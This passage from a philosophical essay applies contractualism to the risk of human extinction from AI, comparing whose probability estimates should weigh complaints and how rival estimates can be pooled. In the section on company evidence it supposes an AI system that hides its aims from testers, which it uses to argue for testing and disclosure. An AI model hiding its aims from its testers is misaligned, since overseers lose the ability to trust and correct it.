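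A person's attitude to the risk can be revealing even without a precise estimate. In July 2025 Musk said he had somewhat reconciled himself to the possibility that AI would turn out badly, because he would "at least like to be alive to see it happen". He may only have been expressing resignation, but he couldn't offer this as a reason to accept the risk to Ann, who might want to survive.

Beliefs can also affect permissibility indirectly. Developers have seen systems that outsiders haven't, so their fears are evidence about the risk. Scanlon also allows an agent's attitudes to matter when they help us predict what the agent will do. A developer who thinks extinction is practically impossible will probably spend less on preventing it, so even sincere optimism could raise the actual danger and strengthen Ann's complaint.

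### The opinions of the people at risk

The other candidate is the credence of the person who would die. Generic reasons seem to exclude it, because they depend on a person's situation, not their opinions. Two neighbours of the same age who would both die in an AI catastrophe are in the same situation. If one puts *p* at 0.1 percent and the other at 50 percent, and their own credences set the weight, their complaints would be 0.04 and 20 years. It's hard to see how one could have a claim to protection five hundred times as strong as the other's.

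Weighing complaints by people's own estimates of the risk also raises practical problems. A company could weaken everyone's complaints with a reassuring advertising campaign, and an alarming film could strengthen them, though neither would change the danger. A newborn, who has the most to lose from extinction, has no estimate of the risk. And because contractualists look for the strongest complaint on each side, the people with the most extreme estimates would decide the matter. Roman Yampolskiy, whose estimate Scribner quotes as 99.99 percent, would have a complaint worth nearly all the years he has left. Someone extremely optimistic about medicine could likewise inflate the complaint against delay.

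This would come close to giving every sufficiently frightened person a veto. Häggström discusses a similar problem with informed consent, drawing on the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. Hardly any large engineering project would go ahead if each person affected could veto it, but without a veto some of them would bear risks they had never consented to. Häggström concludes that the medical idea of consent doesn't fit projects on this scale, and calls for democratic consent instead.

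The case for the risk-bearer is stronger if we count only reasonable opinions. Suppose Ann has studied the evidence carefully and puts *p* at 20 percent, while an equally careful developer puts it at 1 percent. When the developer tells her that her complaint weighs only 0.4 years, she can reply that contractualism requires a justification to her, and that accepting this one would mean staking her life on odds she has good reason to reject. Hinton's own remark to CNN in August 2026, that anyone who gives such an estimate is "really just making a wild guess", helps her case. If he is right, Ann may well ask why the developer's guess should count for more than hers.

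But Ben can make the same argument. If he has good reason to put *p* at 1 percent, and the developer holds back because Ann puts it at 20, he loses his chance of a cure because of an estimate he reasonably rejects. Putting people in danger may be worse than failing to cure them. That would be a reason to give Ann's complaint extra weight whatever the probability, but it wouldn't show that her estimate is the right one.

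### Minding a risk more than other people do

Some contractualists want to account for differences between people. Tobey Scharding (2021), in *Contractualism and Risk Preferences*, objects that standard contractualist limits on risk ignore differences in people's attitudes to risk, so some people could reasonably reject those limits. Scharding would calculate a population's average risk preference and permit only risks that fall below it.

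A risk preference is different from a credence. Ann might agree that *p* is 5 percent but mind a chance of early death so much that she gives it the weight most people would give to a 10 percent chance. Her complaint would then rise from 2 years to 4 and equal Ben's, although they agree about the odds. If many people are like Ann, risk preferences could matter as much as some of the disagreements between experts.

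However, Scharding's argument gives little support to using people's own credences. Within limits, nobody can tell Ann that she is mistaken about how much she minds a risk, and there is a case for deferring to her on this because it concerns her own values. But she can be mistaken about how large the risk is. The chance that an AI system will kill everyone concerns the rest of the world as well, and she has no special authority on it.

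An average may also be a poor fit for contractualism. People who are more cautious than average could still object that the limit ignores them, which was Scharding's complaint about the standard limits. An average does prevent a single very timid person from stopping everything, but it also makes one person's claim depend on how other people happen to feel.

### What the polls can tell us

Our World in Data (2026) reports in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* that 73 percent of respondents to a Quinnipiac poll that September were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

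We can't turn this into a value for *p*. A parent might be very concerned about an operation that kills one child in a thousand. Somebody else might put extinction at 20 percent and feel little concern, because it seems far off or because they think nothing can be done. Asking people for probabilities directly might not help, since their answers depend heavily on how researchers ask.

A reason also doesn't become generic because a majority shares it. *Generic Moral Grounding* explains that Scanlon's generic reasons don't depend on statistics, and that people in a given position can have such a reason even if only a few of them have grounds to complain. The poll does show that fear of extinction isn't peculiar to a few individuals, unlike the urge to climb a barrier and look at hazardous waste. But if 73 percent of people had been unconcerned, the other 27 percent would have had just as much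 to lose.

A reassuring poll wouldn't amount to permission either. In Scanlon's example, a mother promises her daughter a sewing machine that the daughter secretly doesn't want. *Generic Moral Grounding* argues that a third party can't release the mother from her promise by telling her this. The third party might be wrong, and the decision is the daughter's. The paper suggests that people have a generic interest in this kind of control even if they personally don't care about it. If that is right, Ann's opinion matters because she should have some say over the risks she runs, which is different from using her credence to calculate the weight of her complaint.

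### Agreeing for contradictory reasons

Even if everyone affected by a risk accepts it, someone may still have a complaint, because they may agree only because they hold conflicting beliefs about what will happen. In *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (2004), the economists Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler describe two gentlemen who both want to fight a duel because each is confident of winning. Philippe Mongin calls this kind of agreement spurious unanimity in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2016).

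Suppose each man values winning at 1, losing at −4 and calling off the duel at 0. Each should then fight only if his chance of winning is above 80 percent. Both believe their chance is 90 percent, so both consent. But their chances of winning can't add up to more than 100 percent, so at least one of them has a chance of 50 percent or less. That man is badly mistaken and would be better off calling off the duel.

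Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler respond by weakening the Pareto principle, the rule that society should prefer one option to another if everyone in it does. They would apply it only where people agree about the relevant probabilities.

A race between two countries to build superintelligence could have the same structure. Suppose that people in each country would gain 10 years of life if their own side won and lose 20 if the other side did. Everyone agrees that the race has a 5 percent chance of killing them all, at a cost of 40 years each. If people in both countries are 80 percent sure that their side will win as long as humanity survives, each of them expects to gain

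0.95 × (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20) − 0.05 × 40 = 1.8 years

So everyone consents to the race. But the race is worthwhile for a person only if their side has at least a 74 percent chance of winning, and the two sides can't both have that. People in this example accept a 5 percent risk of extinction because they disagree about which side would win, not about the risk itself. A contractualist who weighed complaints by the risk-bearers' own credences would find no complaint against the race, even though no single set of odds could justify it to both sides.

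The idea that adults are entitled to act on their own beliefs is a reasonable defence of betting, and perhaps even of duelling, as long as nobody else gets hurt. We let people bet on horses although the two parties to a bet can't both be right about the odds. This defence doesn't cover the AI race, because extinction would also kill children and people in countries that weren't taking part.

Contradictory beliefs are less of a problem when people object to AI than when they consent to it. One person may object because they think AI will probably kill everyone, and another because they think it will never be much use and wastes electricity. They can't both be right, but a contractualist doesn't need them to agree, because one person's complaint can be enough to reject a principle. The first person's complaint has to be judged separately, and its strength depends on how well the evidence supports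 that person's fear.

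## What the available evidence supports

Both a person's fear and a developer's confidence can be out of proportion to the evidence. One way to correct for this is to weigh complaints by the evidential probability of extinction, which is the degree of belief that the evidence supports. If the evidence supported 5 percent, Ann's complaint would weigh 2 years, even if she felt sure AI would kill her and the developer felt sure it wouldn't.

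Scanlon's theory leaves room for using the probability that the available evidence supports. Adams (2001), in *Scanlon's Contractualism*, quotes his remark that a claim of reasonableness "presupposes a certain body of information" and a range of relevant reasons. In his 2025 paper, Scanlon adds that we make no moral claim when we call people unreasonable for refusing to believe what the evidence clearly supports. So the probability in a complaint, at least, needn't worsen a problem Adams raises, that contractualists can't say which principles it is reasonable to reject without first deciding what is right. But neither remark settles which information counts.

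### Facts, beliefs and evidence

*Not knowing everything that matters*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, discusses several senses of "wrong" that the philosopher Derek Parfit separates in *On What Matters*. An act is wrong in the fact-relative sense when it would be wrong, in the ordinary sense, if we knew all the morally relevant facts. It is wrong in the belief-relative sense when it would be wrong if our beliefs about those facts were true. It is wrong in the evidence-relative sense when it would be wrong if we believed what the available evidence gives us decisive reasons to believe, and those beliefs were true.

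In the magazine's example, somebody takes a sweet from a baby for fun, unaware that the sweet contains a deadly poison. This saves the baby's life, so it isn't wrong relative to the facts. But it is wrong relative to the person's beliefs, and also relative to the evidence if nothing hinted at the poison. A kinder person might read a label that says the sweet is poisonous to infants, fail to draw the obvious conclusion, and let the baby eat it. That is wrong relative to the facts and the evidence, but not relative to that person's beliefs.

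Likewise, if alignment is hard and the evidence points that way, a developer who builds AI while sincerely believing alignment is easy acts wrongly relative to both the facts and the evidence. If the evidence had misleadingly suggested that alignment was easy, the developer would be wrong only relative to the facts. But evidence about AI seldom gives anyone a decisive reason to believe that it will or won't kill everyone, so to apply Parfit's evidence-relative sense to Ann's complaint, we have to ask whether building AI would be wrong if the odds of extinction were what the evidence supports.

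### The duty to find out

The legal philosopher John Oberdiek defends an evidence-relative standard in *Imposing Risk* (2017) and calls it "epistemic contractualism". Kenneth Simons explains in a 2018 review for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, that Oberdiek reaches this standard by rejecting two alternatives. A purely belief-based account of risk is "suitably practical but insufficiently normative". Anyone can apply it, but it provides no grounds for faulting people who ignore signs of danger and sincerely think they are being safe. A purely objective account sets a proper standard but gives people no usable guidance, largely because the frequency of a harm depends on which cases one counts.

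Oberdiek proposes using a reasonable person's estimate of the risk, a standard he takes from tort law (the law of compensation for injuries). A reasonable person responds properly to the evidence but doesn't have to know everything. Rowe, in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm*, classes this as a subjective account of risk because it refers to the evidence such a person would use. The label is slightly misleading, since the risk-imposer's own opinion doesn't determine the estimate.

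A reasonable person also has to look for evidence before acting. Simons imagines a man who digs a ditch around a stranger, leaving the stranger with an 80 percent chance of falling in. The digger does not know anyone is there but would have found out if he had taken reasonable care. On a belief-based account, he could say that as far as he knew he was endangering nobody. Oberdiek would judge him by what a reasonable investigation would have revealed.

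Oberdiek wants moral rules to guide action, so he limits this duty to what people can find out. He asks for a risk's "gravest characterization" but is otherwise not very specific about how much risk is permissible, and Simons wishes he had said more.

### A dog called Faustus

Burri (2022), in *Conceptualising morally permissible risk imposition without quantified individual risks*, argues that evidential probability often has no definite value. She defines the probability of an event in light of some evidence as the credence that a conscientious and statistically well-versed reasoner would have in it. This reasoner spends a good deal of time looking for relevant data, sets aside whatever is unreliable, and works out how the rest applies to the case.

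Burri imagines a dog owner who wants to know how much danger he creates by walking his Pit Bull, Faustus. He calculates from national statistics that there are about 1.4 accidents per million hours of dog walking. The risk should be higher for Faustus because he belongs to a supposedly dangerous breed and lives in a crowded area, but lower because he is good-natured, usually on a leash, and has an experienced owner.

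An owner who guesses might multiply the national figure by ten for the breed and by two for the crowds, then divide it by five, by two and by two again for other factors. These adjustments, which Burri uses as an example, cancel out, so the owner ends up with the original figure. If the breed actually made an accident a thousand times more likely, rather than ten times, the owner's answer would be a hundred times too low.

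A conscientious reasoner would know that these factors matter but have no data to measure most of them. Burri thinks such a reasoner would decline to give a number, or even a narrow range. We could force the reasoner to choose betting odds, but they wouldn't express a considered judgement. The risk would then be indeterminate, and if the permissibility of walking Faustus depended on the size of the risk, it would be indeterminate too. Burri finds this implausible for something so ordinary. She proposes that owners follow their society's rules about leashes and training, as long as overall statistics support the rules, and make exceptions when a rule doesn't serve its purpose in their circumstances.

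She accepts that a precise figure is sometimes unnecessary. Lisa, for example, is an experienced dog handler who lives in the countryside and always keeps her friendly Labrador on a leash. Everything unusual about her situation makes her safer than average, so if the average risk is acceptable, hers must be too.

### From dog walking to extinction

Burri expects her criticisms to apply well beyond everyday risks, and in one way they apply even more strongly to AI. The owner of Faustus at least has a national average to adjust. No such average exists for superhuman AI, so a reasoner who won't estimate the risk of a dog walk would be unlikely to estimate the risk of extinction.

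Other parts of Burri's argument are weaker when applied to AI. Being unable to tell whether we may build machines more capable than ourselves would be much less strange than hardly ever being able to tell whether we may walk a dog. Burri also objects that a thorough investigation would ask too much of an ordinary person, but a company spending billions of dollars on an AI system can afford to find out far more, so we should count more evidence as available to it. Her alternative works only where a society already regulates an activity on the basis of good statistics, and there are none on how often well-regulated AI projects cause human extinction.

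Lisa's case is more useful because a contractualist also only needs to compare the risk with a threshold, the break-even probability. This comparison was easy for the passengers in Häggström's taxi, whose threshold was tiny, but it is harder for Ann and Ben, whose threshold is 10 percent. Competition between developers may raise the risk, while the opportunity to test systems before release may lower it. Burri says that when relevant factors pull in opposite directions like this, a reasoner can no longer rely on an average as an upper or lower limit.

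Burri's argument is a good reason to distrust any exact value of *p*, but it doesn't show that we can leave *p* out of the decision. We still have to choose. If we hold back because nobody can give a figure, Ben may lose his cure, and if we go ahead for the same reason, Ann bears the danger. A new discovery can also make extinction clearly more or less likely, even if nobody can say exactly how likely it was before.

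### Evidence that only the company has

Parfit refers to "the available evidence" without specifying who must have access to it. The Philosophers' Magazine distinguishes what someone ought to do given the evidence available from what she ought to do given the evidence available to her. For AI, "the available evidence" could mean what a developer already has, what it could obtain with more work, what is public, or what everyone would have if all developers shared their results.

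Suppose the public evidence supports a *p* of 2 percent. A company then runs unpublished tests on its newest system and finds that the system hides its aims from the testers. Assume this result is 60 percent likely if continued development would kill everyone and 7 percent likely if it wouldn't. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in light of new evidence, gives

(0.02 × 0.6) ÷ (0.02 × 0.6 + 0.98 × 0.07) ≈ 15%

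On the company's evidence, Ann's complaint grows from 0.8 years to 6, while Ben's is still 4 years, or a little less if we allow for the greater chance that he won't survive to use a cure. Ann's complaint is then heavier and development should stop, whereas on the public evidence Ben's is heavier and development may continue.

The company can't answer Ann by citing the public evidence. If that were enough, it could keep her complaint at 0.8 years by withholding the results, which wouldn't make her any safer.

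It is also hard to say what the public evidence supports without knowing how it became public. As the magazine points out, we can't work out what somebody ought to do "given only" that she made a promise, because it matters whether she made it freely or under duress. Similarly, we can't judge a company's published tests without knowing whether it published all of them or only the reassuring ones. If outsiders learn that the company is withholding results, they have some reason to raise their estimates of the risk.

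Counting only the evidence a company already has would let the company avoid bad news by not testing. Oberdiek's duty to investigate rules this out, and the example shows roughly how far the duty goes. Before the tests, Ann's complaint against building is only 0.8 years, so the evidence favours going ahead. If the company tests first and stops if it finds deception, which has about an 8 percent chance of happening, Ben's expected loss is 0.08 × 4 = 0.32 years. If the tests find nothing, *p* falls to about 0.9 percent, which makes Ann's complaint against the whole policy about 0.32 years too.

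Testing takes time, and the delay also burdens Ben. But as long as it adds less than about half a year to his complaint, the strongest complaint against testing first is weaker than Ann's complaint against building without tests. The company therefore has to investigate, even though its initial evidence favored Ben.

### What the company has to disclose

Suppose the tests find deception and the company stops work without telling anyone. A rival company that knows only the public evidence still has good reason to put *p* at 2 percent. It carries on, doing nothing wrong relative to its evidence, so Ann may be in nearly as much danger as before.

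Scanlon discusses a similar problem with pollution. He argues that when people need a rule that doesn't yet exist, they must make some effort to establish it as well as behaving well in private, perhaps by saying publicly that it is needed and showing that they are willing to follow it. He also thinks people have strong reasons to want justified confidence that others won't harm them, in addition to their reasons to want not to be harmed. Ann can hardly have that confidence if developers are allowed to keep alarming results secret.

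So the company should disclose the result and enough about its methods for other developers and outside experts to check it. Its shareholders may lose money if competitors learn from the disclosure, but that is a much lighter complaint than Ann's 6 years. The strongest objection would come from people the details would endanger, for instance because criminals could use the information to build a weapon. In that case, the company could publish the finding and give the details only to people it can trust to check them.

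Ben can also have a claim to disclosure. If the public evidence supported a 15 percent risk of extinction and the company's secret tests lowered the estimate to 2 percent, other developers might hold back needlessly. Ben's complaint would then outweigh Ann's, at 4 years to 0.8 years.

Sharing findings can matter even when no single result is alarming. Suppose three companies each find a different warning sign, and each sign alone would raise *p* from 2 to 5 percent. Each company's estimate is still below the break-even probability. But if the signs are independent, together they support a figure of about 26 percent, which puts Ann's complaint at over 10 years. The companies would have to share their findings to discover this, because comparing estimates would show only that all three had arrived at 5 percent. If they had all run the same test on similar systems, however, their results would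 largely duplicate one another, and the combined figure might be little more than 5 percent.

The best evidence to use for a principle covering every developer is what developers would have after reasonable testing and sharing. A company that can't get a rival's secret results may rely on the evidence it has, and the rival is at fault for keeping them secret.

### What people may infer from their own choice

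Contractualists can reach different results from the same facts even when nobody withholds information. Gustafsson and Mogensen (2025), in *Future generations and the evidential veil of ignorance*, show how this happens in a kind of contractualism associated with John Rawls. In it, self-interested people choose principles of justice from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing who they are in society.

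In the first case, the first generation can consume everything and leave no descendants, or it can save so that a second, much richer generation will exist. If the people behind the veil believe that their choice causes one principle or another to govern society, they can work out that they belong to the first generation, because only the second generation's existence depends on that choice. Since they are self-interested, they then choose not to save.

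Gustafsson and Mogensen propose that people deciding whether to save should instead treat their choice only as evidence of which principle governs society. These people can then no longer be confident that their generation comes first. Choosing to save would also be good news for them, because it would suggest that they might belong to the richer generation. They now have a reason to save, even though the possible outcomes and their selfishness are unchanged.

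The second case adds chance. If the first generation doesn't save, its well-being is 5. If it saves, its well-being is 1, and there is an even chance that a second generation will exist with a well-being of 13. The value of saving depends on how someone behind the veil assigns probabilities.

| What the person treats as equally likely | Expected well-being from saving | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
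| Being in the first or the second generation | (1 + 13) ÷ 2 = 7 | Save |
| Being in the first generation with successors, in the first without successors, or in the second | (1 + 1 + 13) ÷ 3 = 5 | Neither |
| The two outcomes of chance, and then each generation that exists in that outcome | ½ × 7 + ½ × 1 = 4 | Don't save |

Gustafsson and Mogensen prefer the last method. When people choose in stages, each of the other two can recommend a plan that, however chance turns out, leaves everyone worse off than another available plan would.

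Their word "evidential" refers to what people can learn from their own choice, so we can't use the paper to decide whether a company's secret tests should count towards *p*. People in Scanlon's theory also know who they are. But anyone who weighs Ann's complaint faces a comparable problem. Besides specifying the possible harms and benefits, they must decide what a person may treat as evidence and how to turn that evidence into probabilities, and either decision can change the verdict.

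### Whether the evidence supports only one figure

Even if developers shared everything they knew, careful people might still disagree about *p*. In philosophy, uniqueness is the view that a body of evidence supports exactly one probability for any given claim, and permissivism is the view that it sometimes supports more than one.

If uniqueness is true, people with the same evidence but different estimates can't all be right. Unless some of the AI experts in the 2022 forecasting tournament had evidence they couldn't pass on, most of them must have misjudged what the evidence supported. That is quite possible, since people are bad at estimating small probabilities, but it doesn't show whose estimate was right.

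Permissivists can explain the disagreement without saying anyone made a mistake. Suppose two researchers study the company's deception tests and agree exactly on how likely the result would be with and without a coming catastrophe. Before the tests, one put *p* at 2 percent and the other at 0.2 percent. Afterwards, the first should put it at 15 percent and the second at about 1.7 percent. Ann's complaint is 6 years by the first researcher's estimate and 0.7 years by the second's, so they disagree about whether to build AI.

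Both revised their estimates correctly. A believer in uniqueness must say that at least one of them started from an unreasonable figure, which is hard to show without past cases to compare. Permissivists also have a problem, because if the first researcher admits that 1.7 percent would have been just as reasonable, it seems arbitrary for her to stay at 15 percent, rather like settling Ann's fate by tossing a coin.

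Permissivism also needs limits. Subjective Bayesianism is the view that a probability is a person's own credence, as long as that person's credences are consistent with one another. Burri quotes the philosopher Alan Hájek's complaint that it "sanctions opinions that we would normally call ridiculous". On this view, a developer could put *p* at one in a trillion and barely change it after the most alarming test results. Burri's standard excludes that developer, because a conscientious reasoner must take proper account of the evidence. But two equally conscientious reasoners might not always end up with the same credence.

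Further investigation can make the dispute less important. If a second, independent test of the same strength also found deception, the two researchers' estimates would rise to about 60 and 13 percent. The estimates would still differ, but both would be above the break-even probability, so both researchers should side with Ann. Developers therefore have an extra reason to investigate when reasonable estimates lie on both sides of the break-even probability.

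If some estimates still imply that Ann could reasonably reject the principle and others imply that she couldn't, there may be no fact about whether she could. Scanlon can accept this, since he allows that some questions about reasons may have no definite answer.

Adams discusses a related difficulty that arises when two complete sets of principles are both reasonable. Adopting one seems to mean reasonably rejecting the other, so neither passes Scanlon's test. Adams suggests that rejecting a set should mean refusing to accept it as a justification for anybody's conduct. People could then live by one set and still accept that others may justify their conduct by the other.

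One could treat estimates the same way, so that Ann kept her own figure of 15 percent but accepted a developer's justification based on 1.7 percent. Adams thinks that when Scanlon allows for more than one acceptable set of principles, he mainly has in mind practices for which several alternatives would work well enough. Extinction risk is different because a developer who goes ahead exposes Ann to the same risk as everyone else, so she can't live by her own estimate while the developer acts on another.

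## Combining rival estimates or keeping the whole range

Ann and the developer therefore need either a shared estimate or a way to decide using several. The usual way to get a shared estimate is pooling, which combines several people's probabilities by a stated rule. Alternatively, they can keep every estimate that remains reasonable given the evidence and give Ann's complaint a range of weights.

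### Whether disagreement should change anyone's mind

In a standard example from the philosopher David Christensen, friends are splitting a restaurant bill. Two of them, who have always been equally good at mental arithmetic, work out what each person owes. One gets 43 dollars and the other gets 45. Both should become much less confident in their answers until they check, since neither has special reason to think the other made the mistake. Philosophers call two people peers on a question if they are equally well informed about it and equally good at judging it. Conciliationism is the view that peers who disagree should move their opinions towards each other's.

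Two researchers who study the same deception tests and arrive at estimates of 15 and 1.7 percent are much like the two friends. If each thinks the other is just as likely to be right, it is hard to see how either can justify ignoring the disagreement.

The philosopher Thomas Kelly replies that the original evidence still counts. If one friend did the sum correctly, the bill supports 43 dollars, and settling on 44 would be wrong. Likewise, if the evidence about AI supports 15 percent, the researcher who read it correctly has more reason to stay there than her colleague has to stay at 1.7 percent. This is true, but it doesn't help anyone who can't tell which of them read it correctly. A permissivist can add that perhaps neither made a mistake, but there can still be only one decision about building AI.

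It is also doubtful that the researchers are peers. The friends can judge each other by years of past sums, but nobody has a record of predicting extinctions. People who disagree about *p* usually also disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether it would seek power, so each has reasons to think the other's judgement is poor. But those reasons come from the views in dispute, so an outsider who holds neither view can't use them. Pooling is therefore most attractive to someone who has to act on other people's estimates, such as a regulator. She would have to combine the estimates herself, because few forecasters in the 2022 tournament changed their minds even after months of argument.

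She would also have to choose how to average the estimates. The arithmetic mean of 15 and 1.7 percent is about 8 percent, but the geometric mean is about 5 percent.

### Three pooling rules

The median is the middle estimate when we put them all in order, or the midpoint of the middle two. The arithmetic mean is the ordinary average. The geometric mean of odds takes more steps. We turn each probability into odds by dividing it by the chance that the event won't happen, so 20 percent becomes 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25. We then multiply the odds together, take the *n*th root if there are *n* estimates, and turn the result back into a probability. For the five estimates used earlier for Ann and Ben (0.1, 1, 5, 20 and 90 percent), the pooled odds are

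(1/999 × 1/99 × 1/19 × 1/4 × 9)^(1/5) ≈ 0.065

which is a probability of about 6.1 percent. Ben's complaint is still 4 years, so a pooled figure above 10 percent favours Ann.

| Rule | All five estimates | Ann's complaint | Without the 90% estimate | With 99.9% in place of 90% | With one in a trillion in place of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 5% | 2 years | 3% | 5% | 5% |
| Arithmetic mean | 23.2% | 9.3 years | 6.5% | 25.2% | 23.2% |
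| Geometric mean of odds | 6.1% | 2.5 years | 1.9% | 14.4% | 0.1% |

With all five estimates, the arithmetic mean favours Ann and the other two rules favour Ben, so the verdict depends on the rule. The 90 percent estimate accounts for more than three-quarters of the arithmetic mean, and without it all three rules favour Ben.

The geometric mean of odds is much more sensitive to how extreme an outlying estimate is. Replacing 90 percent with 99.9 percent should hardly matter to Ann, but it more than doubles the pooled figure and reverses the verdict. A developer who says one in a trillion lowers the figure to 0.1 percent, and one who says zero lowers it to zero, unless somebody else is certain of extinction. The median doesn't have this problem, but one new participant can move it a long way. A sixth person who says 30 percent raises it from 5 to 12.5 percent.

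Averaging *log odds*, the logarithms of odds, is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the odds. *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for the arithmetic mean. Suppose one expert has taken everything into account and the others have nothing to add, but we can't tell which expert it is. We should then treat each estimate as equally likely to be right and take the arithmetic mean, as we did when unsure whether alignment was easy or hard. The arithmetic mean also suits a contractualist because a discounted complaint is proportional to *p*, so averaging the estimates and then weighing Ann's complaint gives the same result as weighing it on each estimate and averaging the weights.

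The essay's main objection to the geometric mean of odds is that the pooled probabilities may not sum to 100 percent. In its example, exactly one of three events must happen. Three experts each give 50 percent to a different event and 25 percent to each of the other two. The pooled probability of each event is about 32.5 percent, so the three sum to only about 97 percent.

For extinction, the discrepancy could be much larger. Suppose two experts both put *p* at 20 percent. One thinks 19 points of this come from an AI takeover and 1 point from a disease designed by AI, and the other thinks the reverse. Pooling their totals gives 20 percent, which favours Ann. Pooling their figures for each cause and then adding the results gives 9.3 percent, which favours Ben.

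The geometric mean of odds can reverse a unanimous verdict, which the arithmetic mean can't do. Suppose one expert puts *p* at 30 percent and *q*, the chance that delay deprives Ben of a cure, at 58 percent, while another puts them at 1 and 1.9 percent. Both should side narrowly with Ann, the first by 12 years to 11.6 and the second by 0.4 to 0.38. But the pooled figures are 6.2 percent for *p* and 14.1 percent for *q*, which favour Ben by 2.8 years to 2.5.

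The geometric mean of odds has the advantage of coming out the same whether people pool their estimates before or after they learn something, as long as they agree on how strong the new evidence is. The researchers who now say 15 and 1.7 percent started at 2 and 0.2 percent, before the deception test. The geometric mean of their odds gives 5.2 percent after the test either way. The arithmetic mean of their probabilities gives 8.7 percent if they pool before the test and then update, and 8.3 percent if they pool afterwards.

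It has also done slightly better in practice. On about 850 resolved Metaculus questions, with recent forecasts counting for more, its average squared error was 0.116, compared with 0.121 for the median and 0.122 for the arithmetic mean. But most forecasting questions are about much more ordinary events than human extinction.

A commenter on *Average probabilities, not log odds* described a lottery in which nine people say the chance of winning is one in 100 million and the tenth says it is one in ten. The arithmetic mean is about one in 100, which makes a ticket seem well worth buying. Another commenter replied with a case in which the tenth person is right. Ten people estimate the chance of catching a virus that contains a certain genetic sequence, but only the tenth has looked up the sequence and found that it belongs to the virus that causes COVID-19. The estimates could be identical in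 the two cases, so no rule that uses only the estimates could be right in both.

### How much weight each estimate should get

A regulator who knows more about the forecasters can give them unequal weights. Suppose she gives some weight to the forecaster who says 90 percent and splits the rest equally among the other four. With the arithmetic mean, she decides for Ann if that forecaster gets more than about 4 percent of the weight. With the geometric mean of odds, the threshold is about 29 percent. So if she uses the arithmetic mean, she can decide for Ben only if she is very confident that the most pessimistic forecaster is wrong.

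Expertise is a natural reason to give one person's estimate more weight than another's, but several kinds of expertise are relevant to the risk of extinction from AI. Engineers know how AI systems work, superforecasters have practice estimating probabilities, and safety researchers know the arguments about catastrophe, though many chose their field because they were already worried. It is hard to rank these kinds of expertise without already having an opinion about the risk.

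Estimates deserve less weight when they merely repeat one another. Suppose the people who gave the three lowest of the five estimates all rely on the same argument, that no technology has ever wiped us out. If we pool those three first and count the result as one estimate alongside the other two, 20 and 90 percent, the geometric mean of odds rises from 6.1 to 20.8 percent, which changes the verdict even though nobody has learned anything new about AI.

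Averaging also fails when forecasters have independent evidence, as the three companies with different warning signs did. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives another example, in which separate evidence moves two experts to 25 percent and the right combined estimate depends on where they started. If both started at 50 percent, the combined estimate should be 10 percent, but if both started at 10 percent, it should be 50 percent. So the regulator needs to know how people reached their estimates as well as what the estimates are.

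Track records would be a better guide than job titles, but in the 2022 tournament the experts' short-term accuracy did not indicate whose estimates of extinction to trust. On the Metaculus questions, giving recent forecasts more weight cut the arithmetic mean's error from 0.138 to 0.122, while switching to the unweighted geometric mean of odds cut it only to 0.130. Weighting by the forecasters' past accuracy reduced the error even more.

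### Complaints with a lower and an upper weight

If no pooling rule or set of weights is clearly right, a single pooled figure may suggest more knowledge than anyone has. Thomas Rowe and Voorhoeve (2018) begin *Egalitarianism under severe uncertainty* with a decision the British government faced in spring 2009, when a new strain of H1N1 influenza was spreading around the world. The government could spend 1.2 billion pounds, about 1 percent of that year's health budget, on preparations that included enough antiviral drugs and vaccine for everyone in the country, or it could spend far less and keep a limited supply. Because the virus was so new, officials had little basis for a precise probability of disaster.

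Imprecise probability represents this kind of uncertainty with a set of probabilities instead of one. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change similarly uses "likely" to mean a chance of 66 to 100 percent. If every estimate of *p* from 0.1 to 90 percent is reasonable, the weight of Ann's complaint ranges from 0.04 to 36 years. If *q* ranges from 2 to 40 percent, Ben's complaint weighs between 0.4 and 8 years.

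Those ranges overlap, so they don't settle which complaint is heavier, though narrower ranges sometimes would. After a second alarming test, the two researchers' estimates of 13 and 60 percent put Ann's complaint between 5.2 and 24 years, which is heavier than Ben's 4 years across the whole range. Burri doubts that a conscientious reasoner could always give even a narrow range, but a wide one is enough if all of it is on the same side of the break-even probability.

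A drawback of separate ranges for *p* and *q* is that they allow combinations no single expert accepts, such as the believer's *p* with the sceptic's *q*.

### The gravest reasonable estimate

When the ranges overlap, one cautious rule is to weigh a complaint by the highest estimate that is still reasonable. The best starting point for this rule is Oberdiek's claim that "risks must be given their gravest characterization" if we are to justify them to potential victims. His example, which Simons discusses in the Jotwell review, is coal mining in West Virginia. To respect the miners' interests, we have to consider the risk to people who work in the mines rather than the lower average for everybody who lives in coal country.

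Oberdiek's claim is about how to describe the people at risk, and the rule extends it to disagreement between experts. This extension seems natural, because if we weigh Ann's complaint at 1 percent when 20 percent is just as reasonable, she can ask why we picked the figure that made her complaint look small. She would have no such objection if we used the gravest estimate.

Simons wonders how far Oberdiek would go. Miners who are inattentive, have existing health problems or refuse to use safety equipment face more danger than other miners. If we have to use the gravest description, it is unclear why we should stop at the average miner. Similarly, for AI, it is unclear where we should stop on the list of experts, whose estimates go up to Yampolskiy's 99.9 percent.

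He also doubts that people divide neatly into those who impose risks and those who suffer them, since most drivers also walk. When everyone imposes similar risks and shares the benefits, using the gravest description may forbid too much. This objection is weaker for AI. Developers would also die in an extinction, but Ann doesn't expose them to any comparable danger, so she is much more like a pedestrian who never drives.

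A more serious problem with the rule is that a single new estimate above the current maximum makes Ann's complaint heavier, but no number of careful low estimates makes it lighter. Even if evidence persuaded ninety-nine out of a hundred experts to lower their estimates, her complaint would weigh the same as long as the remaining expert reasonably held to the current maximum.

### Uncertainty as a burden

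A milder rule gives the highest estimate more weight than the lowest but still counts the lowest. The economist Daniel Ellsberg illustrated the reason for this kind of caution in 1961 with examples about urns. In one version, an urn contains 50 red balls and 50 black ones. A second urn also contains 100 balls, all red or black, but we know only that between 20 and 80 are red. Many people would rather bet on the urn whose contents they know, whichever colour they have to bet on.

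One common formula for such caution is

weight = α × gravest figure + (1 − α) × mildest figure

where α is above one half for a cautious person. If the highest reasonable estimate of *p* is 20 percent and α is 0.6, Ann's complaint is 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 0.04 = 4.8 years. When α is 1, the formula becomes the gravest-estimate rule.

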